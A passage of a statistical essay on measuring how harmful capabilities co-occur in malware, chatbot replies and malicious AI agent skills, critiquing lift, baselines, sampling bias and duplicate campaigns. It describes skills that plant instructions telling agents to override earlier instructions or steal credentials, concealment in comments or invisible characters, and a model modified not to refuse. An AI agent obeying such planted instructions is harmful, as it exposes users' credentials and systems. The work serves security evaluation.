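where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Adding this probability for the observed overlap and every larger one gives the p-value. Ecologists arrived at the same formula when studying which species share islands. Joseph Veech's 2013 model, which Griffith, Veech and Marsh (2016), in *cooccur*, turned into free software, calculates these probabilities directly instead of shuffling the data thousands of times.

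If the capabilities in the rare pair were unrelated, they would overlap in 0.1 programs on average, and the p-value for an overlap of two is about 0.004. This low p-value depends on very few labels. If one of the two programs were wrongly labeled as having one of the capabilities, the overlap would fall to one program and the p-value would rise to about 0.09. In large collections, even a lift of 1.05 can have a tiny p-value. It is therefore best to report the p-value with a measure of the association's strength and the four counts.

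The test also assumes that every program is equally likely to have a given capability. This is a poor assumption for most collections of programs and conversations.

### Mining a catalogue for rules

Rahman and Williams show how to search a catalogue systematically. They took the techniques that version 10 of ATT&CK listed for each hacking group and piece of malware, and kept the 599 lists with at least three techniques. They used association rule mining, which finds rules of the form "if a list has technique A, it probably has technique B". A rule had to hold in at least 10% of the lists (minimum support) and have a confidence of at least 15%.

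The search produced 376 rules linking one technique to another and 4,670 with more than one technique on at least one side. Rahman and Williams report support and confidence for the leading rules but not lift, so a reader can't tell directly which rules reflect an association. If a technique appears in 60% of lists and has no connection with the other techniques, every rule pointing to it will have a confidence of about 60%.

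Command and Scripting Interpreter (running commands and scripts) appears in 62% of the lists, and six of the ten highest-confidence rules predict it. The paper's figures are detailed enough to calculate lift for all ten rules, five of which are shown in the table.

| Rule | Confidence | Marginal rate of second technique | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing → User Execution | 95% | 21% | 4.5 |
| System Owner/User Discovery → System Information Discovery | 86% | 47% | 1.8 |
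| Deobfuscate/Decode Files → Obfuscated Files | 82% | 51% | 1.6 |
| Data Encoding → Command and Scripting Interpreter | 86% | 62% | 1.4 |
| Exfiltration Over C2 Channel → Command and Scripting Interpreter | 82% | 62% | 1.3 |

The first rule is by far the strongest, although its confidence is only nine points above that of the second and fourth. It is also nearly true by definition, because User Execution means that the victim opens a malicious file or link, which is how phishing usually works. The third rule links the category for hiding a payload with the category for recovering it, and these nearly imply each other.

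The most frequent pair in the study is Command and Scripting Interpreter with Ingress Tool Transfer (bringing in further files from outside). The two appear together in 40% of lists. Given their individual rates of 62% and 56%, they would appear together in 35% of lists by chance, so the lift is only 1.15.

A pair could also pass the thresholds without any association. By the Fréchet bounds, these two techniques must appear together in at least 18% of lists. Even at that minimum, the rules in both directions would have had a confidence of about 30% and passed. The confidence threshold apparently removed no pairs, because no technique is in more than 62% of lists, so a pair found together in 10% of lists must have a confidence of at least 16% in each direction.

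The same problem affects the network that Rahman and Williams drew from their rules. They linked one technique to another if the confidence was at least 51%, the median for the 376 rules. All 32 other techniques in the network point to Command and Scripting Interpreter, and Rahman and Williams infer that many techniques depend on it. This may well be true, since most malicious programs have to run commands somehow, but the links are weak evidence for it because the marginal rate of Command and Scripting Interpreter is above 51%.

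Rahman and Williams acknowledge that their data miss techniques that nobody detected or reported, and that MITRE's automated mapping from reports to techniques may have added bias. They also say that explaining why two techniques occur together needs further investigation.

### Risk factors in chatbot replies

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft study, does report lift, but for chatbot replies rather than malware. The researchers looked for eight behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm. Four are claims that the chatbot is conscious, has human experiences, has a body or has emotions. The other four are encouraging attachment to the chatbot, presenting it as a replacement for people, promising to agree unconditionally, and helping a user violate someone else's privacy.

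Akpinar and colleagues first generated 47,062 replies from prompts designed to bring out these behaviours. A language model labelled each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority vote, which was unanimous in 86.8% of cases, became the final label. One person then labelled 644 of the replies. Their 2,959 decisions matched the language model's labels 92.4% of the time, ranging from 83.1% to 98.9% depending on the behaviour. The researchers chose these replies partly to include enough examples of rare behaviours, so the figures don't measure accuracy in ordinary conversations.

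They used the labels to train a fast classifier that picks out likely cases for a language model to confirm. On a separate set of human-labelled replies, this two-stage detector averaged 86% precision and 76% recall across the eight behaviours.

The researchers then applied the detector to 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in DelusionEval, a collection of real chats that show behaviours linked to delusions. The detector flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of the replies. When a reply contained one behaviour, others appeared in it 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as expected from their overall rates, depending on the behaviour. A behaviour was also 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the reply after one that contained it. Both results cover only seven behaviours, because the detector found too few privacy violations for a stable estimate.

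Akpinar and colleagues caution that these detections are not evidence that any user was harmed, and they warn against using them to judge particular users or conversations. They did not measure what happened to the users. Finding out which patterns predict harm would require a separate study that follows people over time.

Some of the overlap between behaviours probably comes from their definitions. Encouraging attachment means presenting the user's continued company as meeting the chatbot's own emotional needs, and "I miss you" is one of the examples of claiming emotions. A reply such as "I miss you, come back soon" would therefore receive both labels. The study gives one lift for each behaviour instead of one for each pair, so it doesn't show how much of the clustering comes from such overlaps. Detector errors that tend to occur in the same replies could also add to the clustering.

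A lift as high as 15.3 is possible only for a behaviour that the detector flagged in at most 6.5% of replies, so the largest lift does not necessarily indicate the strongest connection.

### When a collection mixes different groups

Pooling different kinds of conversations can produce a high lift even when no behaviour makes another more likely. Suppose 10% of conversations are intense, and each of two behaviours appears in 30% of their replies. In the other 90% of conversations, each behaviour appears in 1% of replies. The two behaviours are independent within each group.

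| | Share of replies | First behaviour | Second behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense conversations | 10% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Ordinary conversations | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All conversations | 100% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.91% |

If the two behaviours were independent across the whole collection, they would appear together in 3.9% × 3.9%, or 0.15%, of replies. They appear together in 0.91%, about six times as often, even though within each group they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts (a lift of 1). A reply with the first behaviour probably comes from an intense conversation, and this alone makes the second behaviour more likely.

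A lift of six is well within the range that Akpinar and colleagues found. Even their highest value doesn't require a direct connection between the behaviours. If 5% of conversations had each behaviour in 30% of replies and the rest had each in 0.1%, lift would be about 18. By the same arithmetic, a behaviour in the table's example would recur in the next reply six times as often as its overall rate predicts, even if each reply in a conversation were independent of the one before.

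Akpinar and colleagues compared the joint rates with rates for the whole collection, so their results can't distinguish behaviours that cause each other from behaviours that appear together because some conversations are more intense than others. Role-play could be one such difference between conversations. In a separate collection of chats with the companion app Replika, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body. Of these, 77.1% described actions between asterisks, as role-players often do, compared with 25.1% of the other replies. A chatbot playing a human character would probably also claim to have emotions and a human past.

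Calculating the baseline within each conversation would remove this effect. If one behaviour appears in four of a conversation's ten replies and another appears in five, two replies should contain both by chance. Adding up these expected counts over all conversations gives a total to compare with the observed one. The 705 conversations average about nine replies, so most would contribute very little individually, but the total could still be informative. This baseline would not correct for changes in intensity during a conversation.

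People monitoring a chatbot benefit from finding a small group of conversations with many risk factors, whatever the reason those factors occur together. The reason matters more to developers, who might otherwise expect suppressing one behaviour to reduce the others.

Mixing different types of program in one collection can also make combinations look rarer than chance predicts. Suppose that half of a collection consists of password stealers, of which 90% steal passwords and 10% encrypt files, and the other half consists of ransomware with the two rates reversed. If the functions are independent within each half, 9% of all programs have both. Across the whole collection, half of the programs steal passwords and half encrypt files, so the expected rate is 25% and the lift is 0.36. Analysing each type separately gives a lift of 1.

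### Larger programs have more of everything

A long program has more room for every function than a short one, and this too makes unrelated functions appear together. It works like the mixture of conversations, but with a continuous range instead of two groups. Suppose that the chance of finding any capability in program i is s(i) times that capability's average rate, where s averages 1 over the collection. The joint rate of two otherwise unrelated capabilities is then the product of their marginal rates times the average of s². This gives

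lift = 1 + variance of s

If half the programs are large and have every capability at 1.5 times the average rate, and the other half are small and have them at 0.5 times the average, the variance is 0.25 and every pair of capabilities has a lift of 1.25.

The lists in Rahman and Williams's study contain between 3 and 64 techniques, with an average of 13.6. Differences in length alone could produce the lift of 1.15 for their most frequent pair if the standard deviation were about 5.3 techniques, and the actual figure is probably higher. The formula is rough for techniques this common, because a rate can't rise above 100%, but differences in length could plausibly explain the whole association. Some of those differences must come from uneven reporting, so uneven reporting can create associations as well as hide techniques.

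Cancer researchers face the same difficulty with genetic alterations in tumours. Two genes may be altered in the same tumour because they work together, or only because that tumour has many alterations. Canisius, Martens and Wessels (2016) examined 404 kinds of alteration in 3,386 tumours in *A novel independence test for somatic alterations in cancer*. A simple test that multiplied marginal rates found 21,627 pairs that occurred together significantly often, almost a third of those tested. When they allowed for the number of alterations in each tumour, no pair remained significant at their main threshold and only one did at a looser threshold.

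Their test was sensitive enough to find real patterns. It detected 111 of 112 pairs of neighbouring genes that are usually altered together because they are in the same stretch of DNA. It also found 181 pairs that were altered together less often than chance, while the simple test found three. Among programs, two ways of surviving a restart might likewise appear together less often than chance, since a programmer who has used one has less need for the other. Differences in program size could easily hide such a pattern.

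### Baselines that keep totals fixed

Canisius and colleagues estimated a separate probability for each gene in each tumour. For programs, the probability that program i has capability j would be

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^(μ(j) + λ(i)))

where μ(j) is lower for common capabilities and λ(i) is lower for programs with many capabilities. The researchers chose these values so that the expected totals matched the observed total for every gene and every tumour. Multiplying the two probabilities within each tumour, then adding the products, gives the expected overlap. In their small example, two genes are each altered in two of five tumours. The simple baseline predicts an overlap of 0.8 tumours, and theirs predicts 1.5.

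Ecologists have an older method that matches the totals exactly. In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff compared records of which species lived on which islands with random tables that kept the number of species on each island and the number of islands for each species. The same method works for a small table of programs and their functions.

| | Finds files | Steals passwords | Sends data out | Survives a restart | Total |
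|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Program 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

To create a new table, the analyst finds two programs that each have a capability the other lacks, and swaps those capabilities. For example, Program 2 steals passwords but doesn't find files, and Program 3 does the reverse. After the swap, Program 2 finds files and Program 3 steals passwords, but every total stays the same. Now only Program 1 both steals passwords and sends data out. The analyst repeats such swaps many times to produce a collection of random tables to compare with the real one.

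This example is small enough to count all 28 tables with the same totals. In six tables, no program both steals passwords and sends data out. In 16 tables, one program does both, and in the other six, two programs do.

| Baseline | Expected overlap | Observed overlap divided by expected | Chance of an overlap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability totals fixed (Fisher's test) | 0.67 | 3 | 7% |
| Capability and program totals fixed | 1 | 2 | 21% |

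The overlap looks less surprising with the second baseline because Programs 1 and 2 each have three of the four capabilities, so any two capabilities are likely to appear together in those programs.

*Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) tested nine ways of generating random tables on data that contained no real associations. A sound method should have reported a pattern about 10% of the time. The three methods that kept each species' total fixed reported one in 6% to 14% of cases on average, compared with 40% to 70% for the other six. Fixing each island's total made much less difference, which seems to conflict with the tumour results. But Gotelli's test tables came from islands with between one and seven finch species, and he measured patterns across the whole table instead of testing individual pairs. Fixing each sample's total probably matters more when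 those totals vary as widely as they do in tumours or in Rahman and Williams's lists.

Some ecologists objected that Connor and Simberloff's method was too conservative, because competition between species might itself affect how many species live on an island. The equivalent objection is serious for AI-written programs. In Set B, 25 programs have all four functions and 75 have none. Any table with the same totals must be identical to Set B, so the expected overlap for every pair is 25, the same as the actual overlap. The method therefore detects no association, even though every program with any of the functions has all four.

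The independence baseline tests whether functions concentrate in the same programs, for whatever reason. The baseline with fixed program totals tests whether two particular functions appear together more often than expected, given how many functions each program has. This second baseline works best with a long list of capabilities, because with only four, the pair under test makes up half of the list used to measure each program's size. An evaluator can also compare programs with similar numbers of lines of code, a measure of size that doesn't depend on the labels.

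### Testing thousands of pairs

Comparing every pair of capabilities requires many tests. ATT&CK's 15 tactics form 105 pairs. The 222 techniques in MITRE's April 2026 version form 24,531 pairs, and the five techniques added in October raised the total to 25,651. Even if none of the 24,531 pairs were really associated, testing each at the usual 5% level could produce about 1,200 false positives.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 24,531 pairs, a pair would need a p-value below about 0.000002 to count as significant. The correction makes even one false finding unlikely but misses many real associations.

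False-discovery control limits the share of errors among the reported findings. With a limit of 5%, no more than about one in 20 reported pairs should be false on average. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position r with a threshold of 5% × r divided by the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and reports that pair and every pair before it.

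Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.035, with the other five above 0.09. The limits for the first five positions are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure reports four pairs. An uncorrected 5% threshold would report five, and the Bonferroni correction would report two.

Neither correction can fix a wrong baseline. Canisius and colleagues simulated tumours in which no alterations were associated but some tumours had many more than others. With the simple test, most pairs looked significant even at very strict thresholds. An evaluator can check for this problem by running the whole analysis on tables shuffled with their totals held fixed. If the real table gives 60 significant pairs and the shuffled tables give 12 on average, roughly 12 of the 60 are probably false positives.

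Removing rare capabilities before testing also reduces the number of pairs. Griffith and colleagues recommend leaving out any pair with an expected overlap of less than one. In their example of 13 finch species on 17 islands, this removed 14 of the 78 pairs, and another seven had too little data to classify. The rule uses only the marginal rates, so it doesn't favour pairs that happen to overlap. However, it can remove rare functions that matter a great deal for harm, and an evaluator needs more samples to study those.

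### Why larger combinations run out of data

There are more possible combinations of three or more capabilities than there are pairs, but each combination is much rarer. In Rahman and Williams's data, 44 techniques each appear in more than 10% of the lists, and on average they appear in 23%. The next table shows how many of the 599 lists would contain a given combination if its techniques occurred independently and each appeared in 23% of the lists.

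| Techniques in the combination | Possible combinations of 44 techniques | Expected number of lists with a given combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 946 | 32 |
| 3 | 13,244 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 135,751 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1,086,008 | 0.4 |

A combination of five techniques found in only two lists would have a lift of about five. With more than a million combinations to search, chance alone would produce a great many of these. These techniques are common, and the expected counts are also low for rarer capabilities in smaller combinations. If capabilities each appeared in 5% of programs, even a combination of three would be expected less than once in a collection of 599.

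For combinations of three or more capabilities, the baseline should be the number expected from the associations between pairs, rather than from assuming independence. If two capabilities have a lift of 3 and a third is unrelated to both, the lift for all three is also 3, even though the third appears with the other two no more often than chance.

Rahman and Williams found that Phishing alone predicts User Execution with 95% confidence. Adding Command and Scripting Interpreter to the rule leaves the confidence at 95%, and adding Ingress Tool Transfer instead raises it to 99%. Five of their ten leading rules with several techniques are versions of this one, and the other five all predict System Information Discovery. Most of the 4,670 rules with several techniques may similarly be versions of a much smaller number of associations.

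The best protection against false positives is to name a few important combinations, such as finding files, stealing passwords and sending data out together, before looking at the data. An evaluator who wants to search more widely can look for combinations in half of the programs and test them in the other half. If the search turns up 20 combinations, the correction for multiple testing has to cover 20 tests instead of a million, but each test uses only half the programs.

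## How the choice of samples creates or hides combinations

The tests for association did not account for how the samples were chosen. Samples are usually chosen because they look harmful, and that choice can create or remove an association between two functions. Recent studies of malicious agent skills show several ways this happens. An AI agent follows a skill's written instructions and runs its scripts with the user's permissions, so an attacker can hide harmful behaviour in either the instructions or the scripts.

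### Three collections of malicious skills

For *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They used text-matching rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed them and confirmed 157 as malicious. The 157 skills contain 632 individual harmful features, which the paper calls vulnerabilities, for an average of 4.03 each.

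Liu and colleagues sorted these features into 13 patterns and six attack phases adapted from ATT&CK. They found that 107 of the 157 skills (68.2%) span three or more phases. The paper's totals for single phases, pairs of phases and skills with many phases imply the full distribution: 22 skills have one phase, 28 have two, 57 have three, 39 have four, ten have five and one has all six.

The next table shows the six most frequent pairs of phases, with the overlap expected if the two phases were unrelated.

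| Pair of phases | Skills with both | Expected | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution and Credential Access | 89 | 80 | 1.11 |
| Execution and Impact | 82 | 82 | 1.00 |
| Execution and Exfiltration | 76 | 68 | 1.12 |
| Credential Access and Impact | 73 | 74 | 0.98 |
| Credential Access and Exfiltration | 67 | 61 | 1.09 |
| Exfiltration and Impact | 63 | 62 | 1.01 |

Liu and colleagues call the first two pairs the canonical attack pattern for skills. Both pairs are common, but of the 157 skills, 118 include Execution, 109 include Impact and 107 include Credential Access, so large overlaps are unavoidable. The paper's conditional rates have the same weakness. Of the skills that collect data, 83.1% also use supply-chain techniques such as downloading and running outside code, which Liu and colleagues describe as tight coupling. But at least 118 of all 157 skills (75%) use those techniques, so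 the lift is at most 1.11.

The paper also tests pairs of individual patterns with Fisher's exact test. Credential harvesting and sending data to an outside server appear together in 58 skills, while 43 have only the first, 21 only the second, and 35 neither. The p-value is 0.020 and the odds ratio is about 2.2. Liu and colleagues interpret the odds ratio to mean that skills with credential harvesting are 2.3 times as likely as chance to send data out. The actual difference is smaller, since 57% of those skills send data out, compared with 38% of the others, and the lift is 1.14. They also report that the result survives a Bonferroni correction, but it doesn't, because the threshold for their 91 pairs would be about 0.0005.

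The other test supports the paper's main claim that malicious skills have split into two types. Data Thieves download and run remote scripts, while Agent Hijackers tell the agent to override its earlier instructions.

| | Overrides instructions | Does not override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs remote scripts | 8 | 110 | 118 |
| Does not run remote scripts | 16 | 23 | 39 |
| Total | 24 | 133 | 157 |

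If the two patterns were unrelated, about 18 skills would have both. Only eight do, which gives a lift of 0.44, an odds ratio of about 0.1 and a p-value below 0.001. The paper defines Data Thieves as the 110 skills with only the first pattern and Agent Hijackers as the 16 with only the second, so no skill can be both types. The evidence for a split is therefore the shortage of skills with both patterns.

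In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a single registry, SkillsMP. They searched the sample for code and text that handles passwords, keys or tokens, ran 3,156 candidates with fake credentials, and reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously. They judged 437 careless and 83 malicious. Of the malicious skills, 31 (37.3%) combine at least two of six attack patterns, most often an evasion technique with remote exploitation, such as a reverse shell.

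The paper doesn't report how many skills have both remote exploitation and evasion. Remote exploitation appears in 55 of the 83 skills and evasion in 34, so at least six must have both. At most 31 can, because only 31 skills combine patterns at all. About 23 would have both by chance, so this pair, the most common combination in the study, could be more or less frequent than chance predicts. The totals for each pattern also show that at least 25 of the 31 combined skills have exactly two patterns.

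MalSkillBench, Guo and colleagues' benchmark, has 703 skills from public sources and 3,214 generated by a language model. Each skill has only one behaviour label, so the benchmark can't be used to calculate a third figure for how often one skill combines several behaviours. But it is the only one of the three collections that contains both public and generated samples.

The 68.2% and 37.3% measure different things. The first is the share of skills with at least three of six phases, and the second is the share with at least two of six patterns. Using a threshold of two for both widens the gap, since 135 of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills (86%) have at least two phases. Their categories also include manipulating the agent's behaviour (under Impact), which has no direct equivalent in the other study's list. The samples differ too, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked only for skills that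 expose credentials. The share of skills found to be malicious also varies widely, from 0.16% in the first study to 0.49% in the second. In another registry, ClawHub, the security company Snyk confirmed malicious instructions in 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%).

None of these studies establishes that AI wrote the malicious skills found in the wild. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found signs of AI assistance, such as mentions of Copilot or Claude in the notes attached to code changes, in 72% of the cases where developers had carelessly left credentials in their code, but that figure doesn't cover the malicious skills. The skills are programs for AI agents to use, and a person with a text template could have written many of them. They still show how sampling can change a count of combinations, whoever wrote the samples.

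### Collections that admit only harmful samples

In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson showed that two unrelated diseases can appear associated among hospital patients, because either disease can put a person in hospital. Berkson's bias can affect any collection of items chosen because they have at least one of the features being studied.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 programs, and two independent behaviours each appear in 100 of them, so that ten programs have both. Lift equals the overlap times the size of the collection, divided by the product of the two totals. Here it is 10 × 1,000 / (100 × 100), or 1. If a researcher studies only the 190 programs with at least one of the behaviours, the overlap and the two totals stay the same, but lift falls to 10 × 190 / (100 × 100), or 0.19. Leaving out the 810 programs with neither behaviour makes the two look like alternatives that programmers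 rarely combine, even though they are independent in the full collection.

The effect is weaker when there are more ways to qualify. If ten independent behaviours each appear in 10% of programs and any one of them is enough, 65% of programs qualify and the lift for each pair is 0.65.

In Liu and colleagues' data, the lift for remote scripts and instruction override is 8 × 157 / (118 × 24), or 0.44. Adding 197 skills with neither feature would raise it to 1, and the researchers started with more than 98,000 other skills. If none of those had either feature in a harmful form, lift across the whole collection would be about 278. Whether the association is negative or positive therefore depends on whether the comparison includes harmless skills. The higher value isn't very informative either, because it mostly reflects that both features occur in malicious skills and not in ordinary ones.

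Berkson's bias probably has little effect on the narrower question of whether attackers treat the two techniques as alternatives. If attackers chose each of the six phases independently, at roughly the rates found in the 157 skills, they would produce fewer than two skills with no harmful phase for every 157 with at least one. The selection would therefore have removed only one or two skills made by attackers from the table, far fewer than the 197 needed to cancel the correlation.

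One way to avoid the bias is to select samples by a third behaviour. All 101 skills that harvest credentials would count as malicious whether or not they ran remote scripts or overrode instructions, so the association between those two behaviours could be measured among them without this bias. In this collection, however, at least 83 of the 101 come from a single attacker.

Sorting samples after collecting them can also create a combination in the results. Liu and colleagues divide the skills into three levels of sophistication. By their definitions, a basic skill cannot have undocumented functions, while an advanced skill must have them, along with an evasion technique and at least five patterns. Their finding that undocumented functions appear in 0% of basic skills and 100% of advanced ones therefore follows from the definitions and would be the same whatever attackers did.

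### One campaign counted 85 times

A single attacker made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitates a different brand, but all of them share 26 lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. A single decision about what to put in the template is therefore counted 85 times in the statistics.

If all 85 of the campaign's skills span three or more phases, only 22 of the other 72 skills do. Counting the campaign as one skill gives 23 out of 73, which lowers the share of skills spanning three or more phases from 68.2% to about 32%. The paper doesn't give the number of phases for the campaign's skills, but its other counts allow a partial check of this assumption.

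- Of the 85 skills, 83 both harvest credentials and run remote scripts, which gives them at least two phases.
- At most 35 skills outside the campaign have an Execution phase, because 118 have one in total.
- The 39 skills without an Execution phase have only 68 phases between them. Since no more than 22 skills have a single phase, at most 12 of these 39 can have three or more.

At most 47 skills outside the campaign can therefore span three or more phases, so at least 60 of the campaign's 85 must do so. Counting the campaign once would give a share between 32% and 66%. The share would be 32% only if all 85 qualified, which their shared template makes plausible but not certain. The skills didn't all receive the same labels, despite the template. Only 58 skills in the whole collection are labeled for both credential harvesting and sending data to an outside server, so at least 25 of the 83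 lack the second label.

Including the campaign's skills can also reverse an association. Across all 157 skills, credential harvesting and remote scripts appear together 88 times, compared with 76 expected by chance. Outside the campaign, they appear together in five of 72 skills, compared with about eight expected by chance. That shortfall is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that other attackers favour the pair.

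Much of the negative correlation between remote scripts and instruction override may also come from the campaign. Only 24 skills override instructions, so the template evidently doesn't cause that label. If none of the campaign's skills has the label, removing them raises the odds ratio from 0.1 to about 0.4, and the correlation is no longer significant at the 5% level. If instead all eight skills with both patterns belong to the campaign, removing the campaign strengthens the negative correlation. A table of the 72 other skills would show whether either case is true.

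Duplication is at least as common in other collections. In Guo and colleagues' wild sample, two accounts contributed 569 of the 703 skills (81%). Their method may have increased this share, because they started with publicly reported skills and then looked for others from the same accounts. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top10 v0.5*, guidance from a non-profit software security group, describes a campaign of 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts that all used the same server.

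Grouping skills by account doesn't catch every copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues traced one payload to 330 files in 70 code repositories, under 15 skill names. Liu and colleagues found a family of skills spread across three publishers. Shared server addresses, identical passages and similar code are better evidence of a common source, though unrelated attackers may copy the same public example.

Whether to merge copies depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone estimating what users are likely to encounter should keep all 85 copies, preferably weighted by number of installations. Someone studying which functions attackers choose to combine should count the campaign once. Publishing both rates takes little extra work and shows how much of a result depends on one attacker.

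### Related programs from the same request

Generated collections have a milder version of the same problem. Saha and Shukla's 977 MalGEN programs came from only 120 objectives. Two programs written for the same objective are likely to have similar functions, so the collection provides less information than 977 unrelated programs would.

The loss can be calculated from the variance of an average. Let x be 1 if a program has a given combination and 0 if it doesn't, with variance v. Suppose each objective produces m programs, and any two programs from the same objective have correlation r. The sum of those m values includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of r · v each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

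(v / m) × [1 + (m − 1) · r]

Without the correlation, the variance would be v/m. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of programs by it gives the effective sample size. Averaging over many objectives reduces the variance but leaves this factor unchanged.

For MalGEN, m averages 977/120, or 8.14. With an illustrative correlation r of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7.14 × 0.5, or 4.57, so the 977 programs give about as much information as 214 independent ones. A joint rate of 25% would have a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points instead of three. If r were 0.1, the effective number would be about 570, and if programs from the same objective always had the same label, it would be 120. Saha and Shukla don't report this correlation, but anyone with the labels for each program could estimate it.

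The programs are also related through the eight models that wrote them. Each model produced about 122 programs on average, so even a correlation of 0.05 between programs from the same model gives a design effect of about 7 and an effective sample size of about 140. This matters when the results are meant to apply to models outside the study. More programs from the same eight models would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed eight divided by that correlation, which is 160 here.

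When groups differ in size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of samples. In Liu and colleagues' collection, one campaign forms a group of 85 skills and the other 72 skills can each be treated as a group of one, so m is 46.5. If all the campaign's skills had the same value of x, the 157 skills would give only as much information about a simple average as between three and four independent ones, because more than half of the values averaged would reflect one attacker's choice. Counting the campaign once is much better, since it gives 73 samples of equal weight.

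Resampling by group avoids having to estimate r. The analyst draws 120 objectives at random from the original 120, allowing repeats, takes all the programs from each objective drawn, and recalculates the joint rate or lift. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate confidence interval. Drawing individual programs instead would treat related programs as separate evidence and make the interval too narrow.

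The same method works for campaigns but is unreliable when one campaign is very large. Liu and colleagues' collection has 73 sources, so the large campaign would be missing from about 37% of the resamples. If all its skills span three or more phases, the share of skills that do so would be around 31% in those resamples, 68% in resamples that include the campaign once, and 79% in those that include it twice. The resulting wide interval correctly shows that the overall share depends on one source, but its exact limits mean little.

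### Filters that keep only what works

Researchers often discard programs that don't build, run or show harmful behaviour in a test. This removes many useless samples, but it can also raise or lower the share of programs in the sample that combine harmful capabilities.

Each function added to a program is another part that can break or trigger an alert. The next table starts with equal numbers of one-function and four-function programs and applies two invented filters, assuming that the functions succeed or fail independently.

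| Filter | One-function programs kept | Four-function programs kept | Four-function share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Every function must work (80% chance each) | 80% | 41% | 34% |
| At least one function must be observed (30% chance each) | 30% | 76% | 72% |

MalGEN's requirement that a program run is closer to the first filter, since some attempts failed when separately written parts didn't fit together. MalSkillBench uses a rule of the second kind, passing a generated skill if at least one expected behaviour occurs. Guo and colleagues gave rejected skills up to three more attempts, with feedback on what had gone wrong. After these retries, 94.5% of attacks in code passed, as did 91.9% of attacks split between code and instructions, and 75.8% of attacks in instructions alone. Instruction-only attacks passed 89.7% of the time when the skill's whole stated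 purpose served as cover, but 62.5% of the time when the attacker's text was concealed in comments or invisible characters. A collection of passing skills will therefore contain too few of the best-hidden instructions.

Liu and colleagues' test has a similar effect on wild skills. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if it did something suspicious during a run of at most 60 seconds. They also examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, such as code that waits for a certain date or a certain kind of computer. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the 157 confirmed skills are only about 4% of the malicious ones. Skills with many functions may be overrepresented among the confirmed skills, because each extra function is another chance for suspicious behavior to appear during the run.

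The filter probably also favoured attacks in code, because it sent skills to human review for stolen fake credentials, unexpected network traffic, decoded hidden code or attempts to gain higher permissions. A skill that only tells the agent to ignore its safety rules may produce none of these signs. If the filter mainly removed such skills, the true correlation between remote scripts and instruction override could be more negative than the one in the table. This effect would be in the opposite direction from Berkson's bias.

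Samples selected by a registry's own verdicts inherit the biases of its scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals* is a dataset of automated verdicts from ClawHub. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 entries marked malicious (73%), while SkillSpector, a scanner that looks for risky instructions to agents, flagged only 14 (7%). Yet SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 entries marked suspicious. A researcher who studied only the malicious entries would see mostly bundled malware and could easily conclude that attackers rarely combine it with manipulative instructions.

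### Generated and wild samples as evidence

A detector's measured recall can depend as much on the source of the samples as on the detector itself. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 87.9% of those collected in the wild. Its recall on the remaining skills, nearly all of them generated, was therefore about 7%. Another tool, AI-Infra-Guard, did worse on the wild skills, catching 74.0% of them compared with 86.6% of the full benchmark.

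VirusTotal did well on the wild skills because most of them deliver known kinds of malware. It caught 99.3% of the wild skills labelled Malware Delivery but only 9.1% of those labelled Credential Theft. These figures measure whether it recognised a whole skill as malicious, but an extractor's sensitivity to individual functions could vary in the same way. If an extractor found each function 88% of the time in wild samples and 7% of the time in generated ones, and its misses were independent, it would find both functions in 77% of two-function wild samples and 0.5% of two-function generated ones. The difference between the two groups' joint rates would then reflect the extractor's sensitivity more than how often the samples actually combine functions.

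Generated samples are better evidence about AI systems, because the researchers know which model wrote them, what it was asked to do and how often it failed. But the researchers also decide what to request. Guo and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers of skills in each of 108 categories, so the frequency of a behaviour in their generated set reflects that quota. They used a version of the Qwen3.5-35B model modified not to refuse requests, and gave it two real examples of malicious code or prompts for each skill. Any combination in the output may have come from those examples, so the set would be poor evidence of what an ordinary model adds unprompted.

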